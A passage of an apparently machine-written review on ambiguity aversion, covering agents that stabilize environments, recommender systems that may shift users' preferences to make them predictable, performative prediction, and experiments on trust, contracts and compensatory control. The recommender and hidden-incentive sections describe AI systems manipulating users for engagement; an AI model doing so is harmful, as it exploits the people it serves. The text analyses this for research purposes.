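The agents could also push the system. Each agent chose a sequence of target states, and its push at each step equaled the next target minus the state its model predicted. For example, suppose p is 4 and the target for y is always 0.5. Without a push, 0.5 would become 1, so the agent applies a push of −0.5 at every step. If noise moves the state to 0.51, the next state is 0.4996. The error shrinks instead of growing, so the agent can predict many steps ahead.

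The agent still needed a good model to know how hard to push the system. Holding the system too close to one state made the model worse, because the agent saw little of what happened elsewhere and had to guess. Hübler and Pines found that steering the system through a chaotic or random sequence could reduce errors, because the agent then gathered data across the whole range. They also found that adding a little noise could help for the same reason.

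These agents were not ambiguity-averse. Like the agents trained to minimize surprise, they aimed for accurate predictions whether or not they knew the probabilities. The simulation also had no penalty for control, which makes control look more attractive than it would be in most real environments.

### Keeping things where they belong

People stabilize their surroundings too, and in 1995 Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass proposed that AI systems could do the same to make their surroundings easier to reason about. In their examples, people put their glasses back in the same cupboard, eat dinner at the same time and keep enough supplies that they needn't check before starting a task. Someone who always leaves important papers on the desk doesn't need to remember to read them. Each habit takes a little effort but saves the person from having to think about the same question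 repeatedly.

*Simplifying the environment* (Sotala, 2016) suggested that almost any AI system might have a reason to simplify its environment, making it more predictable in ways that suit the system's goals. The paper proposed adding this to the list of "convergent instrumental goals", which are goals that are useful for nearly any final goal, such as acquiring resources. An environment with fewer interacting parts takes less computation to navigate.

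Suggested examples include heated buildings, insurance and the layers of software that let programmers ignore the details of a machine. Sotala also proposed that people's dislike of ambiguity might be an adaptation that makes them simplify their surroundings. This would reverse the usual economic account, in which agents simplify because they dislike ambiguity, but Sotala offered no test of the idea.

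A commenter objected that most of the examples have other explanations. People with ordinary risk aversion buy insurance even when they know the odds. They may also resist change because changing something that works is more likely to do harm than good. Habits and conventions save effort, which any efficient agent would want. Sotala accepted these points. The original post had already suggested that simplification might be part of a more general drive to acquire resources or improve one's thinking.

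Another example was the Go program AlphaGo, which seemed to give up points to make the rest of the game simpler. Sotala conceded that there was no source for this good enough to cite formally. A program that maximizes its chance of winning would also give up points. If one move wins by a single point 90% of the time and another wins by 20 points 80% of the time, the program should choose the first. Go's rules also involve no unknown probabilities. A player is uncertain about a position mainly because nobody can calculate all the possible continuations.

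The three explanations make different predictions when simplifying leaves the risk unchanged. An ambiguity-averse agent would pay to replace a bet on an urn whose contents are unknown with an equally good bet on a fair coin, but an agent that is only risk-averse would not. An agent that wants to save computation would pay only if the coin saved it some calculation. None of Sotala's examples distinguishes ambiguity aversion from the other two motives in this way.

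Simplicity is also less attractive when there are opponents. Sotala notes that losing Go players sometimes complicate the game on purpose, hoping their opponent will make a mistake. An agent that handles complexity better than its rivals has a reason to preserve it or add more. The commenter gave further examples, including encryption and the ink squid release to confuse predators.

Hübler and Pines found something similar when two agents tried to control the same environment. The environment usually followed the agent with the more complicated goal. If one agent tried to hold the state constant and the other tried to make it alternate between two values, the state alternated. The losing agent's prediction errors were much larger, and it often did better when it stopped trying to control the environment and predicted what the winner would do instead. In the most stable arrangement, one agent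 was in control and steered the environment through an almost chaotic sequence.

### Predictors that change people

A program that predicts human behaviour may also be able to influence it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks do best by changing users' preferences so that users become more predictable.

Suppose a recommender system shows a user one item per visit, and the user is equally likely to want football or news. The system gets a click half the time. If it could change the user so that they wanted football nine times out of ten, it could show football every time and get 0.4 more clicks per visit. If the change took five visits during which the user clicked on nothing, the system would lose 2.5 clicks and recover them within seven more visits. A system has a reason to make this change if it values future clicks,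 but not if it values only the next one.

This incentive doesn't require ambiguity aversion, but pessimism could strengthen it, just as it could lead an agent to rearrange an unfamiliar room. Suppose users of a familiar type click 50% of the time, and users of an unfamiliar type click between 30% and 70% of the time. A Bayesian system that expects the middle of that range gains nothing by changing unfamiliar users into the familiar type. A maxmin system assumes unfamiliar users click only 30% of the time, so it expects to gain 0.2 clicks per visit, provided it already knows how to change them.

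*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how a company could deliberately make its users more predictable. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts: bias, variance from limited data, and noise that no model can predict. Better models and more data reduce the first two. A company that can influence its users can also reduce the noise by pushing them towards what it predicted they would do.

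In Shmueli and Tafti's fictional example, a platform wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers use an app at the wheel. It predicts the behaviour of a sample of drivers, then adjusts the notifications it sends them to make their behaviour match the predictions. Suppose it predicts that a driver will use the app 30% of the time, but the driver would otherwise use it 20% of the time. If extra notifications raise this to 28%, the squared error falls from 100 to 4. The predictions look much more accurate, but the driver is more dangerous. The insurer may also find that the predictions are much worse for drivers the platform hasn't influenced.

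Shmueli and Tafti show that such a strategy is possible and cite evidence that platforms have the tools for it, but they don't present evidence that any platform has used it. The platform they describe also explicitly aims to reduce prediction error, whereas recommender systems usually aim for clicks or viewing time.

### Forecasts that come true

Juan Perdomo and three co-authors gave the general problem a name, performative prediction, in 2020. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about. In their framework, the data distribution D depends on the deployed model θ, whose expected loss is

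$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after people had responded to it. A stable model and an optimal model can be very different.

For example, suppose a platform forecasts a chance θ that a user will watch a match, and promotes the match more when the forecast is higher. The actual chance is 0.1 + 0.8θ. If the platform starts with a forecast of 0.2, the user watches 26% of the time. After retraining, the forecast is 0.26 and the user watches 31% of the time. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which matches how often the user watches but has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 1 would make the user watch 90% of the time and reduce the error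 to 0.10, and a forecast of 0 would do equally well. The platform therefore minimizes its error by either promoting the match heavily or hiding it, because both make the user more predictable.

Ordinary retraining doesn't find these extreme forecasts, because it treats the data as fixed. But a company that tried many forecasters and kept the most accurate would tend to select ones that make such forecasts. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this kind of hidden incentive in 2020, using simple simulations in which an outer training loop copied the more successful learners. Some learners then improved their results by changing their future inputs, even though the inner training rewarded only immediate performance. Regularly moving the learners between environments reduced the problem, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

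Micah Carroll and three co-authors, including Russell, simulated recommender systems in 2022. Training the systems for long-term engagement gave them an incentive to shift users' preferences, and penalizing unwanted shifts could prevent this while keeping users engaged. The users were simulated too, so the results can't show how easily real people's preferences change.

### What happens to real users

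Experiments on real platforms have found effects of very different sizes. Shmueli and Tafti cite a study published in 2014 in which Facebook researchers hid some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 people for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A larger change to the feed also had little effect on opinions. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarization.

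In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a clearer effect among users of X, formerly Twitter. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to new accounts that the algorithm had led people to follow, and that they kept following afterwards. This kind of influence can therefore continue after the algorithm is switched off.

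Audits that use automated accounts can examine the recommendations without changing anyone's opinions. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots copy the viewing histories of real YouTube users and then follow the site's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan material than the real users did, especially when those users watched a lot of it. Following the recommendations might therefore make viewing more uniform, but the study doesn't show that the system changed anyone's preferences.

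None of these studies measured whether people became easier to predict, and a system that promotes engaging posts can change opinions without gaining anything from it. To test Russell's claim, researchers would need to compare how predictable similar users become under systems trained for immediate clicks and systems trained for long-term engagement. They would also need to measure users' choices outside the recommended feed, since people can look predictable because a platform offers them less variety.

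## Uncertainty about other agents, monitoring and predictable partners

Other agents are often the least predictable part of an environment. A firm can't look up the odds that a supplier will deliver late or a rival will bid high. Strategic ambiguity is economists' term for not knowing the probabilities of other agents' actions. An ambiguity-averse agent can respond by learning about the others, choosing options that don't depend on them or restricting what they can do. But unlike the urns used in ambiguity experiments, people may change their behaviour when someone watches or controls them.

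### A safe option in a coordination game

In *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, Kelsey and le Roux (2014) used a game in which two players choose at the same time. The row player picks Top or Bottom, and the column player picks Left, Middle or Right. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
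| Bottom | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

Both players do well at Bottom and Left or at Top and Middle, but they prefer different outcomes and can't talk to each other. Right gives the column player a payoff of x whatever the row player does. If a maxmin column player thinks Top could have any probability, she values both Left and Middle at 0, so she picks Right for any positive x.

Standard game theory rules out Right for every value of x in the experiment. If x is 120, Right always pays more than Middle, which pays at most 100, so the row player can assume that the column player won't choose Middle. Bottom then pays the row player more than Top against either Left or Right. A column player who expects Bottom for this reason picks Left and gets 300. If x is 60, the column player can do better than Right by picking Left with probability one quarter and Middle with probability three quarters,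 which pays 75 on average whatever the row player does. This is the same kind of hedge as tossing a coin to choose a colour in urn B.

Jürgen Eichberger and Kelsey developed a theory in which players don't fully trust their predictions of each other. A pessimistic player puts a weight of 1 − δ on a best guess about the opponent and δ on the worst possible payoff. A pessimistic column player therefore values Left at only 300(1 − δ), even if their best guess is that the row player will certainly choose Bottom. If δ is 0.5, this player picks Right whenever x is above 150.

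Kelsey and le Roux had 80 students in Delhi and Exeter play the game with six values of x. Among column players, 30% chose Right when x was 60, 73% when it was 120 and 98% when it was 260. But the row players chose Top and Bottom about equally often, so Left was worth only about 150 on average. Anyone who foresaw this should have taken Right when x was 170 or more, and an ordinary risk-averse player might have taken it at 120. The choices of Right at 60 are harder to explain this way, but x was 60 in the last round, and some players may have kept choosing Right out of habit. Kelsey and le Roux suggest a follow-up in which column players face a computer that picks Top or Bottom with known odds.

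The same students also bet on an Ellsberg urn between rounds. Choosing the colour with known odds was almost uncorrelated with choosing Right, so a person's dislike of ambiguous urns may be a poor predictor of how they deal with other people. In an earlier experiment by Eichberger, Kelsey and Burkhard Schipper, people's choices suggested that they found a grandmother who knew nothing about strategy a more ambiguous opponent than a professor of game theory. Calford found that people's play depends on their opponent's attitude to uncertainty as well as their own.

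An agent without a safe option may do more of the work itself. Suppose it wants a shared fund to reach 16. If it expects the others to give 10, it gives 6, but if it plans for a worst case in which they give only 4, it gives 12. Eichberger and Kelsey predicted that ambiguity aversion would raise contributions in such situations. Di Mauro and Castro (2011) found that people did contribute more when their partner's behaviour was ambiguous than when they knew the odds. The partner was a computer, so generosity towards another person can't explain the difference.

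### When bidders know each other's values

An agent can also try to learn about the others, but public information changes what everyone does. Suppose two people submit sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. The painting is worth 65 to one and 63 to the other. If both know this, the weaker bidder will bid as much as 63, and the stronger will win by bidding slightly more, for a profit of about 2.

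Now suppose each bidder knows only their own value and that values are spread evenly between 45 and 65. In theory, each should bid halfway between 45 and their own value. The stronger bidder then bids 55 and makes a profit of 10. Keeping the values private helps the stronger bidder here because the values are close together. If the painting were worth only 47 to the weaker bidder, the stronger would make 18 with public values and still 10 with private ones. These differences cancel out on average when the values are independent draws from a known range, but bidders do better with private values if they tend to be similar.

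None of this requires ambiguity aversion. Public information can hurt a bidder with a single prior because the rival responds to it. If the bidder learned the rival's value secretly, the rival would bid as before, so Good's theorem on free information would apply and the bidder would lose nothing.

In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan (2008) tested whether people prefer public values anyway. They recruited 124 people at Berkeley and measured their ambiguity aversion with urns. Most stayed for an auction, and the results cover 105 of them. Participants bid in ten rounds, each with a new partner and new values. The experimenters drew both from the same range, so the values were usually close together, but participants didn't know the range.

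Before bidding, participants said whether they wanted both values to be public or private and how much this was worth to them, up to 10 dollars. The experimenters then assigned them to one version at random. Those who got their preferred version paid the amount they had named, and the others received it as compensation.

Participants earned 8.04 on average with private values and 5.91 with public ones. They bid less aggressively than theory predicts, since full competition with the ten pairs of public values would have left an average profit of 2.85. Jamison and Karlan write that about half the participants chose public values, but their table lists 72 of the 105, or 69%.

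More ambiguity-averse participants were more likely to prefer public values. Jamison and Karlan estimate that 50% of participants with no ambiguity aversion preferred them, compared with 72% of those who were somewhat averse and 88% of the most averse. The most averse group would pay about $3.70 for public values, while the group with no aversion valued them at slightly less than zero. Controlling for risk aversion hardly changed these results.

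Jamison and Karlan suggest that ambiguity-averse bidders prefer public values because they worry about facing a rival with a high value, which makes the private auction look worse than it is. The same worry should make people bid more when they don't know the distribution of values, but Yan Chen and two co-authors found that they bid less. People may also have chosen public values to avoid having to think about their rival. This fits the finding that participants who bid in multiples of five were more likely to prefer public values. Telling people their profits after each round would help separate the explanations, because someone who stopped wanting public values once they saw the cost probably hadn't been acting on ambiguity aversion.

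In *Ignorance is bliss*, Agranov and Schotter studied games in which players want to coordinate but one of them will gain more than the other. They found that a well-meaning announcer can help the group by describing the payoffs vaguely, because this hides the inequality.

### Trust and betrayal

Trusting someone also means depending on a choice with unknown odds. In a standard experiment, the first player can take 10 for each player or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 15 each and a selfish split of 8 for the first player and 22 for the second. A risk-neutral first player should trust if the chance of getting 15 is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

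Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked first players for the lowest chance of getting 15 they would accept. The average answer was 54% when the second player decided, 32% when a random device decided and the second player just received the money, and 37% when there was no second player. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that being betrayed hurts people beyond the money they lose. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the comparison in other countries. People generally demanded better odds when a person decided than when a random device did, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six countries.

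First players didn't know what share of second players would be trustworthy. Bohnet and colleagues argued that ambiguity aversion still can't explain the higher demands, because each person names a threshold and trusts only if the actual share is at least that high. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, object that this assumes people consider each possible share separately. A risk-neutral maxmin agent that did so would name 2/7, since that threshold is best whatever the share is. But someone who thinks about their overall chances of ending up with 15, 10 or 8 doesn't know the odds of any of the three, so their attitude to ambiguity can affect the threshold they name.

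Li and colleagues compared three kinds of ambiguity among 248 students in Rotterdam. One group bet on which of three letters was on a card from a deck of unknown composition. A second group bet on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and the third group bet on a partner's choice in a trust game with an added middle option. For each outcome and each pair of outcomes, the researchers found the known chance of winning 15 euros that the student considered as good as the bet.

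This design separates ambiguity aversion from beliefs about the partner. Whatever someone believes, if they are neutral towards ambiguity, their three answers for single outcomes average 1/3 and their three answers for pairs average 2/3. These averages add up to 1, and any shortfall from 1 measures ambiguity aversion. For the card, the averages were 0.33 and 0.60, a shortfall of 0.07. The shortfall was 0.01 for the snacks and −0.05 for the trust game, and neither differed significantly from zero. These students were averse to ambiguity about the card but not about other people, and they showed no betrayal aversion.

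In the trust game, people treated likely and unlikely outcomes as more alike than their beliefs justified, and they did this more than with the cards or snacks. As a result, people tend to prefer betting on a partner when a good outcome is unlikely and on a card when it is likely.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker had earlier found that more ambiguity-averse people trusted less. This is compatible with the average person being neutral to ambiguity about partners, because individuals can still vary in their attitude to it. Fairley and co-authors likewise found that tolerance for ambiguity explains some of people's willingness to trust.

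Other recent evidence also counts against a general aversion to betrayal. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, ran two studies with 841 participants, matching the perceived chances of winning in a trust game and a lottery. People were more willing to risk money on the partner than on the lottery, possibly because signalling distrust makes people uncomfortable. Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, also found people more willing to trust than to gamble alone. Information about a partner's likely behaviour affected trust more when it was a precise probability than when it was ambiguous.

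### Writing a contract under ambiguity

An agent that can't predict a partner can try to bind the partner with a contract, but a contract whose payments depend on ambiguous events creates more ambiguity. Suppose two firms will share a profit of 10, and the chance of high demand is between 0.38 and 0.62. One contract gives the whole profit to the first firm if demand is high and to the second if demand is low. If both firms are maxmin, each values this contract at 3.8, for a total of 7.6. A fixed, equal split is worth 5 to each firm, or 10 in total.

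In 1998 Sujoy Mukerji argued that ambiguity aversion can explain why real contracts are often incomplete, meaning they don't specify what happens in every case. Detailed conditional payments might give each firm a reason to invest in a joint project, but ambiguity-averse firms value these payments too little to invest. Economists have used similar models to explain why a firm might buy its supplier instead of relying on a contract. Buying the supplier gives the firm more control, but in this account control is a means of getting the investment made.

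Mukerji (2003), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Cost-Plus Procurement Contracts*, considers a buyer whose supplier doesn't know the odds of different production costs. The more ambiguity-averse the supplier is, the weaker the incentive the buyer should offer for keeping costs down.

Suppose the average cost could be anywhere from 80 to 120, and the supplier could cut it by 10 with effort that it would pay 2 to avoid. A risk-neutral Bayesian supplier who expects a cost of 100 would accept a fixed price of 92 and make the effort, because it keeps the savings. A maxmin supplier would demand 112. If the buyer also expects a cost of 100, it would rather reimburse the maxmin supplier's actual costs than pay 112, even though the supplier then has no reason to save money. The buyer might also pay to monitor the supplier's effort, which is less necessary under a fixed price.

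An ambiguity-averse employer doesn't always need to monitor a worker. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll considered an employer who knows only some of the things a worker could do and judges each contract by its worst case. The best contract pays the worker a fixed share of output. Suppose the employer knows that the worker can produce 100 with effort that costs the worker 9. With a 30% share, the worker would gain 21 after the cost of effort, and will do something else only if it is at least as good for the worker. The worker's pay must therefore be at least 21 on average, so average output is at least 70 and the employer keeps at least 49 on average. No other contract guarantees the employer more, and this one works even if the employer never finds out what the worker did.

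Contracts may also be vague for reasons unrelated to ambiguity aversion. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when some parts of a partner's performance are unverifiable, it is often best to leave other, verifiable parts unspecified. For example, a buyer who can't prove in court that goods are of poor quality may want a contract that leaves them free to order fewer next time. Here "strategic ambiguity" means deliberate vagueness, not ignorance of what others will do.

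### When control lowers effort

Direct control can make a partner more predictable but less helpful. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) report an experiment in which one participant, the principal, benefited from the effort of another, the worker. The principal could set a minimum before the worker chose how much effort to make. Workers who faced a minimum were less motivated to perform well, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. Most principals did not set one.

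An ambiguity-averse principal might choose control where a Bayesian would not. Suppose a worker left alone will supply between 5 and 35 units of effort, while a worker who faces a minimum of 10 will supply exactly 10. A Bayesian who expects 20 units from the free worker leaves the worker alone. A maxmin principal, who judges each option by its worst case, compares 5 with 10 and imposes the minimum. This raises the worst case by 5 units but lowers expected effort by 10 units, by the Bayesian's estimate.

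Most of Falk and Kosfeld's principals evidently didn't reason this way, or thought the worst case was less bad. Their willingness to leave workers free fits the finding that people don't especially dislike ambiguity about others. The size of the effect on workers is also uncertain. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment several times and reported in 2012 that control had hidden costs, but they were usually too small to cancel its benefits.

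People may not want to monitor a partner after the fact, even when they can, because they might discover a betrayal. According to *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, institutions that successfully govern social and economic life commonly give people the option to avoid painful knowledge. Someone who dislikes betrayal more than unknown odds could therefore want less information about a partner.

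### Being unpredictable on purpose

An agent can also use other people's dislike of ambiguity against them. Suppose cheating on a tax return gains 10 if nobody checks it and costs 40 if the tax agency audits it. A risk-neutral taxpayer who knows the odds will cheat if the chance of an audit is below 20%. If the agency audits 15% of returns and announces this, such taxpayers cheat. But if it keeps the rate secret, a maxmin taxpayer who thinks it could be anywhere from 5% to 25% plans for 25% and pays the tax, so the agency gains compliance without auditing more returns.

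Secrecy can also backfire. If the agency announces that it audits 22% of returns, no risk-neutral taxpayer cheats, but if it keeps the rate secret, a taxpayer who likes ambiguity may hope the rate is 12% and cheat. Snow and Ronald Warren showed in 2005 that more ambiguity about audits makes ambiguity-averse taxpayers more honest and ambiguity-loving ones less so. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses, so an agency can't safely assume that secrecy will deter people on average. Auditing returns at random with known, sufficiently high odds is more reliable because it deters people whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

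In theory, a sender whose interests differ from the listener's can sometimes improve the outcome by using ambiguous language. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that such language significantly changed the behaviour of people who were good at Bayesian updating. The ambiguity-averse people in this group changed their behaviour partly to reduce the ambiguity they faced.

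An agent may therefore want to predict others while staying unpredictable itself. In the auction for the painting, the stronger bidder makes about 2 if both values are public and 10 if both are private. If this bidder secretly learned that the rival would bid 54, it could win by bidding slightly more than 54 and make about 11. Jamison and Karlan's participants could only choose whether both bidders' values were public or both were private, so we can't tell from their choices how much people would pay for one-sided knowledge.

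An agent who needs other people's cooperation does worse by being unpredictable. In Kelsey and le Roux's game, a row player who coordinates successfully with the column player gets 100 or 300. If the column player can't tell what the row player will do and picks the safe option, Right, the row player gets at most 55. If the row player could credibly promise to choose Bottom, the column player would have a good reason to pick Left, and both would earn more than if the column player picked Right.

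## The human desire for control and structure under uncertainty

Someone who can't predict a partner or a rival may come to want more order in general. Researchers have tested this idea far more in people than in artificial agents. The best-known psychological theory predicts that people who lose control will look for order elsewhere, even where it gives them no control over their own problems.

### Order as a substitute for control

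Compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008, holds that people need to see the world as orderly and that a sense of personal control normally helps them do so. If they lose that sense, events start to look random, which is unpleasant. They then put more faith in an outside source of order, such as a powerful government or a God who intervenes in events. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds a last step, in which people regain their sense of control and return to their own goals once they see the world as orderly again.

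Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, list four ways people restore a sense of control. People can strengthen their belief in their own abilities, side with a powerful system that seems to act for them, or look for clear rules in the situation that troubles them. The theory's boldest claim is that they can also seek simple, consistent patterns in unrelated matters. After a burglary, a shopkeeper might fit a steel door, which makes another burglary less likely, or take up astrology, which only makes the world seem more orderly.

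The theory treats predictability as a more basic need than control. *When and Why Does Belief In a Controlling God Strengthen Goal Commitment?* (Landau, Khenfer and colleagues, 2018) found that belief in divine control helped people pursue their goals only if it made their surroundings seem predictable. Thinking of God as working in mysterious ways had no such effect.

If the need for order comes first, losing control should trouble some people more than others. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020), in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, asked 161 students at Leiden to recall a situation they couldn't control. Students with a stronger need for structure, meaning a preference for simple and predictable interpretations of the world, rated their lack of control as more important and more unpleasant. Both correlations were modest, around 0.3. Independent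 readers saw no such difference in the stories, so the students with a stronger need for structure probably hadn't recalled worse events.

### God, government and patterns in noise

*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported five studies. In the first, participants described a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none. They then rated how likely it was that God or some other nonhuman being was at least partly in control of the universe. Those who recalled an event they had no control over gave higher ratings. The difference didn't appear among participants who rated their belief in God as a creator, which suggests that people who recalled a lack of control wanted order and not just comfort.

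In another of the experiments, people with a lowered sense of control defended their social and political system more strongly. Casting doubt on such systems led people to exaggerate their own control. Kay and colleagues found that, across 67 countries, a lower sense of personal control went with more support for government control. Kay and others later compared beliefs before and after an election in Malaysia. They think people who see their government as unstable may turn to God for the order it no longer provides, as Kellogg Insight's *Government or God* explains.

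Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, tested whether people who lack control see patterns that aren't there. The table shows results from five of their six experiments. The effect size d, calculated here from the published test statistics, is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations.

| Source of low control | Measure | Low control | Comparison | People | d |
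|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback on a puzzle | Need for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Random feedback on a puzzle | Images seen in 12 pictures without one | 5.2 | 3.5 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Memory of lacking control | Belief in a superstitious connection | 4.9 | 3.5 | 41 | 0.6 |
| Memory of a threat without control | Images seen in 10 patterns of random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | 25 | 0.9 |
| Memory of a threat without control | Belief in a conspiracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 25 | 0.9 |
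| News of a volatile stock market | Remembered bad reports about a company (true number 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 44 | 0.7 |

In Whitson and Galinsky's experiment on threats, both groups recalled a threatening situation, but only one group recalled having been in control. In the sixth experiment, recalling a lack of control again made people see more images and conspiracies, unless they first completed a questionnaire about a value that mattered to them. The researchers took this to mean that people see patterns to relieve an unpleasant feeling, and do so less if something else has relieved it.

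The stock market experiment is the closest to a study of ambiguity. Participants read 16 good and 8 bad reports about company A, and 8 good and 4 bad ones about company B. In a stable market 58% invested in B, compared with 25% in a volatile one. The researchers attribute this to a false impression that B had more bad news, and the memory results support that explanation. But an ambiguity-averse investor would also prefer A, because there is twice as much information about it, and might care more about this when the market looks uncertain.

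These effects are large, but the samples are very small. Whitson and Galinsky argue that a small study can reach statistical significance only if the effect is large, and that the results all point the same way. But the consistency is a little suspicious. Nine of the ten main comparisons have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and the tenth has a p-value of 0.09. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this big if there is no real effect.) Small studies of a real effect would usually produce more varied results, some much clearer and some not significant.

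### What the replications found

In seven experiments, Van Elk and Lodder found that threatening people's sense of control had no effect on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs or the tendency to sense the presence of another being (*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, 2018).

Van Elk and Lodder redid a meta-analysis of 55 experiments by Landau, Kay and Whitson, which had found an average correlation of 0.24 between a threat to control and the search for order. They found strong signs that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. Correcting for this and for an apparent coding error lowered the correlation to 0.19. Such corrections are inexact, so the true effect could be even smaller.

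In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) repeated the first God experiment with 829 people, and Kay was a co-author. The original had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculate that an experiment of that size would detect an effect as large as the meta-analyses suggest only 12% to 17% of the time.

The researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data. On a seven-point scale, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrolled event rated their belief in a controlling God at 2.55 on average, slightly below the 2.76 of those who recalled a controlled one. American participants averaged 3.37 after recalling an uncontrolled event and 3.20 after recalling a controlled one. After adjusting for religiosity, the Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect,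 and the American data were about 11 times as likely.

The task was also meant to make participants feel less in control of their lives, but they felt as much in control as everyone else, even though they agreed that they'd had little control over the event they described. Some of the events weren't threatening, which helps explain the result. One participant, for example, described a neighbour quietly paying for dinner. The replication therefore shows that this memory task doesn't make people more religious, but not how they would react to losing a job or a home.

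Kay and colleagues had asked participants for pleasant memories so that a bad mood couldn't explain their result, but mood may matter. In two experiments reported in *Lacking Control* (2011), people who lacked control in a bad situation saw more illusory patterns, while those who lacked it in a good situation saw fewer. This is hard to reconcile with *Compensatory control*, a 2009 review by Kay, Whitson and others, which attributes the effects to lack of control rather than to threat or negativity in general.

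The evidence on anxiety is thin as well. Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (*On the belief in God*, 2008) had 47 people imagine something frightening. More anxious people believed more strongly in a controlling God, but only if the researchers had lowered their sense of control. Patheos' *Out of control* (2009), a blog post on the study, points out that the calm people in this low-control group were strikingly irreligious. Their low scores may account for the result as much as any comfort anxious people found in God.

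Conspiracy beliefs have received the most follow-up research. In *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of −0.05 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) ran six online studies for *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, and these also cast doubt on the connection. The same three researchers found more support for it when they studied a real event. In *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (2022), they reported that tornado victims came to believe more in conspiracies about the weather, and that changes in the victims' sense of control predicted changes in these beliefs.

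Correlations have held up better than experiments. Among Hoogeveen and colleagues' American participants, those who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, with a rank correlation of −0.14. The Dutch, who are less religious and have a stronger welfare state, showed no such correlation. In *Reasons to believe*, a meta-analysis of 279 studies, conspiracy beliefs correlated at 0.14 with motives to understand the world and at 0.16 with motives to feel safe and in control. These correlations are weak, and cause could run in either direction, since someone who thinks God controls events may conclude that people don't.

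Few of these studies included people outside Western countries. Gibbs and colleagues argue that where people think of themselves mainly as group members, having little personal control may not make the world seem disorderly.

### Paying to be in charge

Economists have measured the desire for control by testing how much money people will give up for it. In an experiment published in 2014, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from these bets to keep control, a sacrifice the researchers call a control premium.

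Ambiguity aversion could explain part of this premium. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and that her partner's chance is somewhere between 50% and 80%. Her best estimate for the partner is 65%, so a Bayesian would bet on the partner. A maxmin agent would compare 60% with 50% and bet on herself, even if she didn't care who answered the question.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, also in 2014, came closer to isolating the value of control itself. A principal could run a project or delegate it to an agent. Whoever ran it chose an effort level, which determined the chance of success. The principal chose an effort level for running the project and stated the minimum effort from the agent at which they would delegate. At that minimum, the principal should find keeping control and delegating equally attractive.

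The researchers later asked the same people to value the two resulting gambles, presented as plain lotteries with known odds. On average, people valued the delegation lottery about 17% more than the other. They had therefore demanded better odds to give up control than they did when control wasn't at stake. Attitudes to risk can't explain this difference, because they affect both valuations.

Unknown odds shouldn't matter either, since the principal delegated only if the agent's effort was at least the stated minimum. But Bohnet and Zeckhauser used the same kind of threshold to study trust. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker's objection, that people may think about their overall chances instead of each possible case, could apply here too.

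### Paying for useless information

People will also pay for information that can't change what they do. In 2010 Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter published experiments in which people faced a choice with one clearly better option, and could first pay to learn how much better it was. Suppose a prize is in box A with a probability of either 0.6 or 1, and is otherwise in box B. A participant should choose A in both cases, so learning the probability is useless. Many participants paid anyway. Eliaz and Schotter concluded that people want to feel confident in a decision when they make it. Further treatments made a general liking for information an unlikely explanation.

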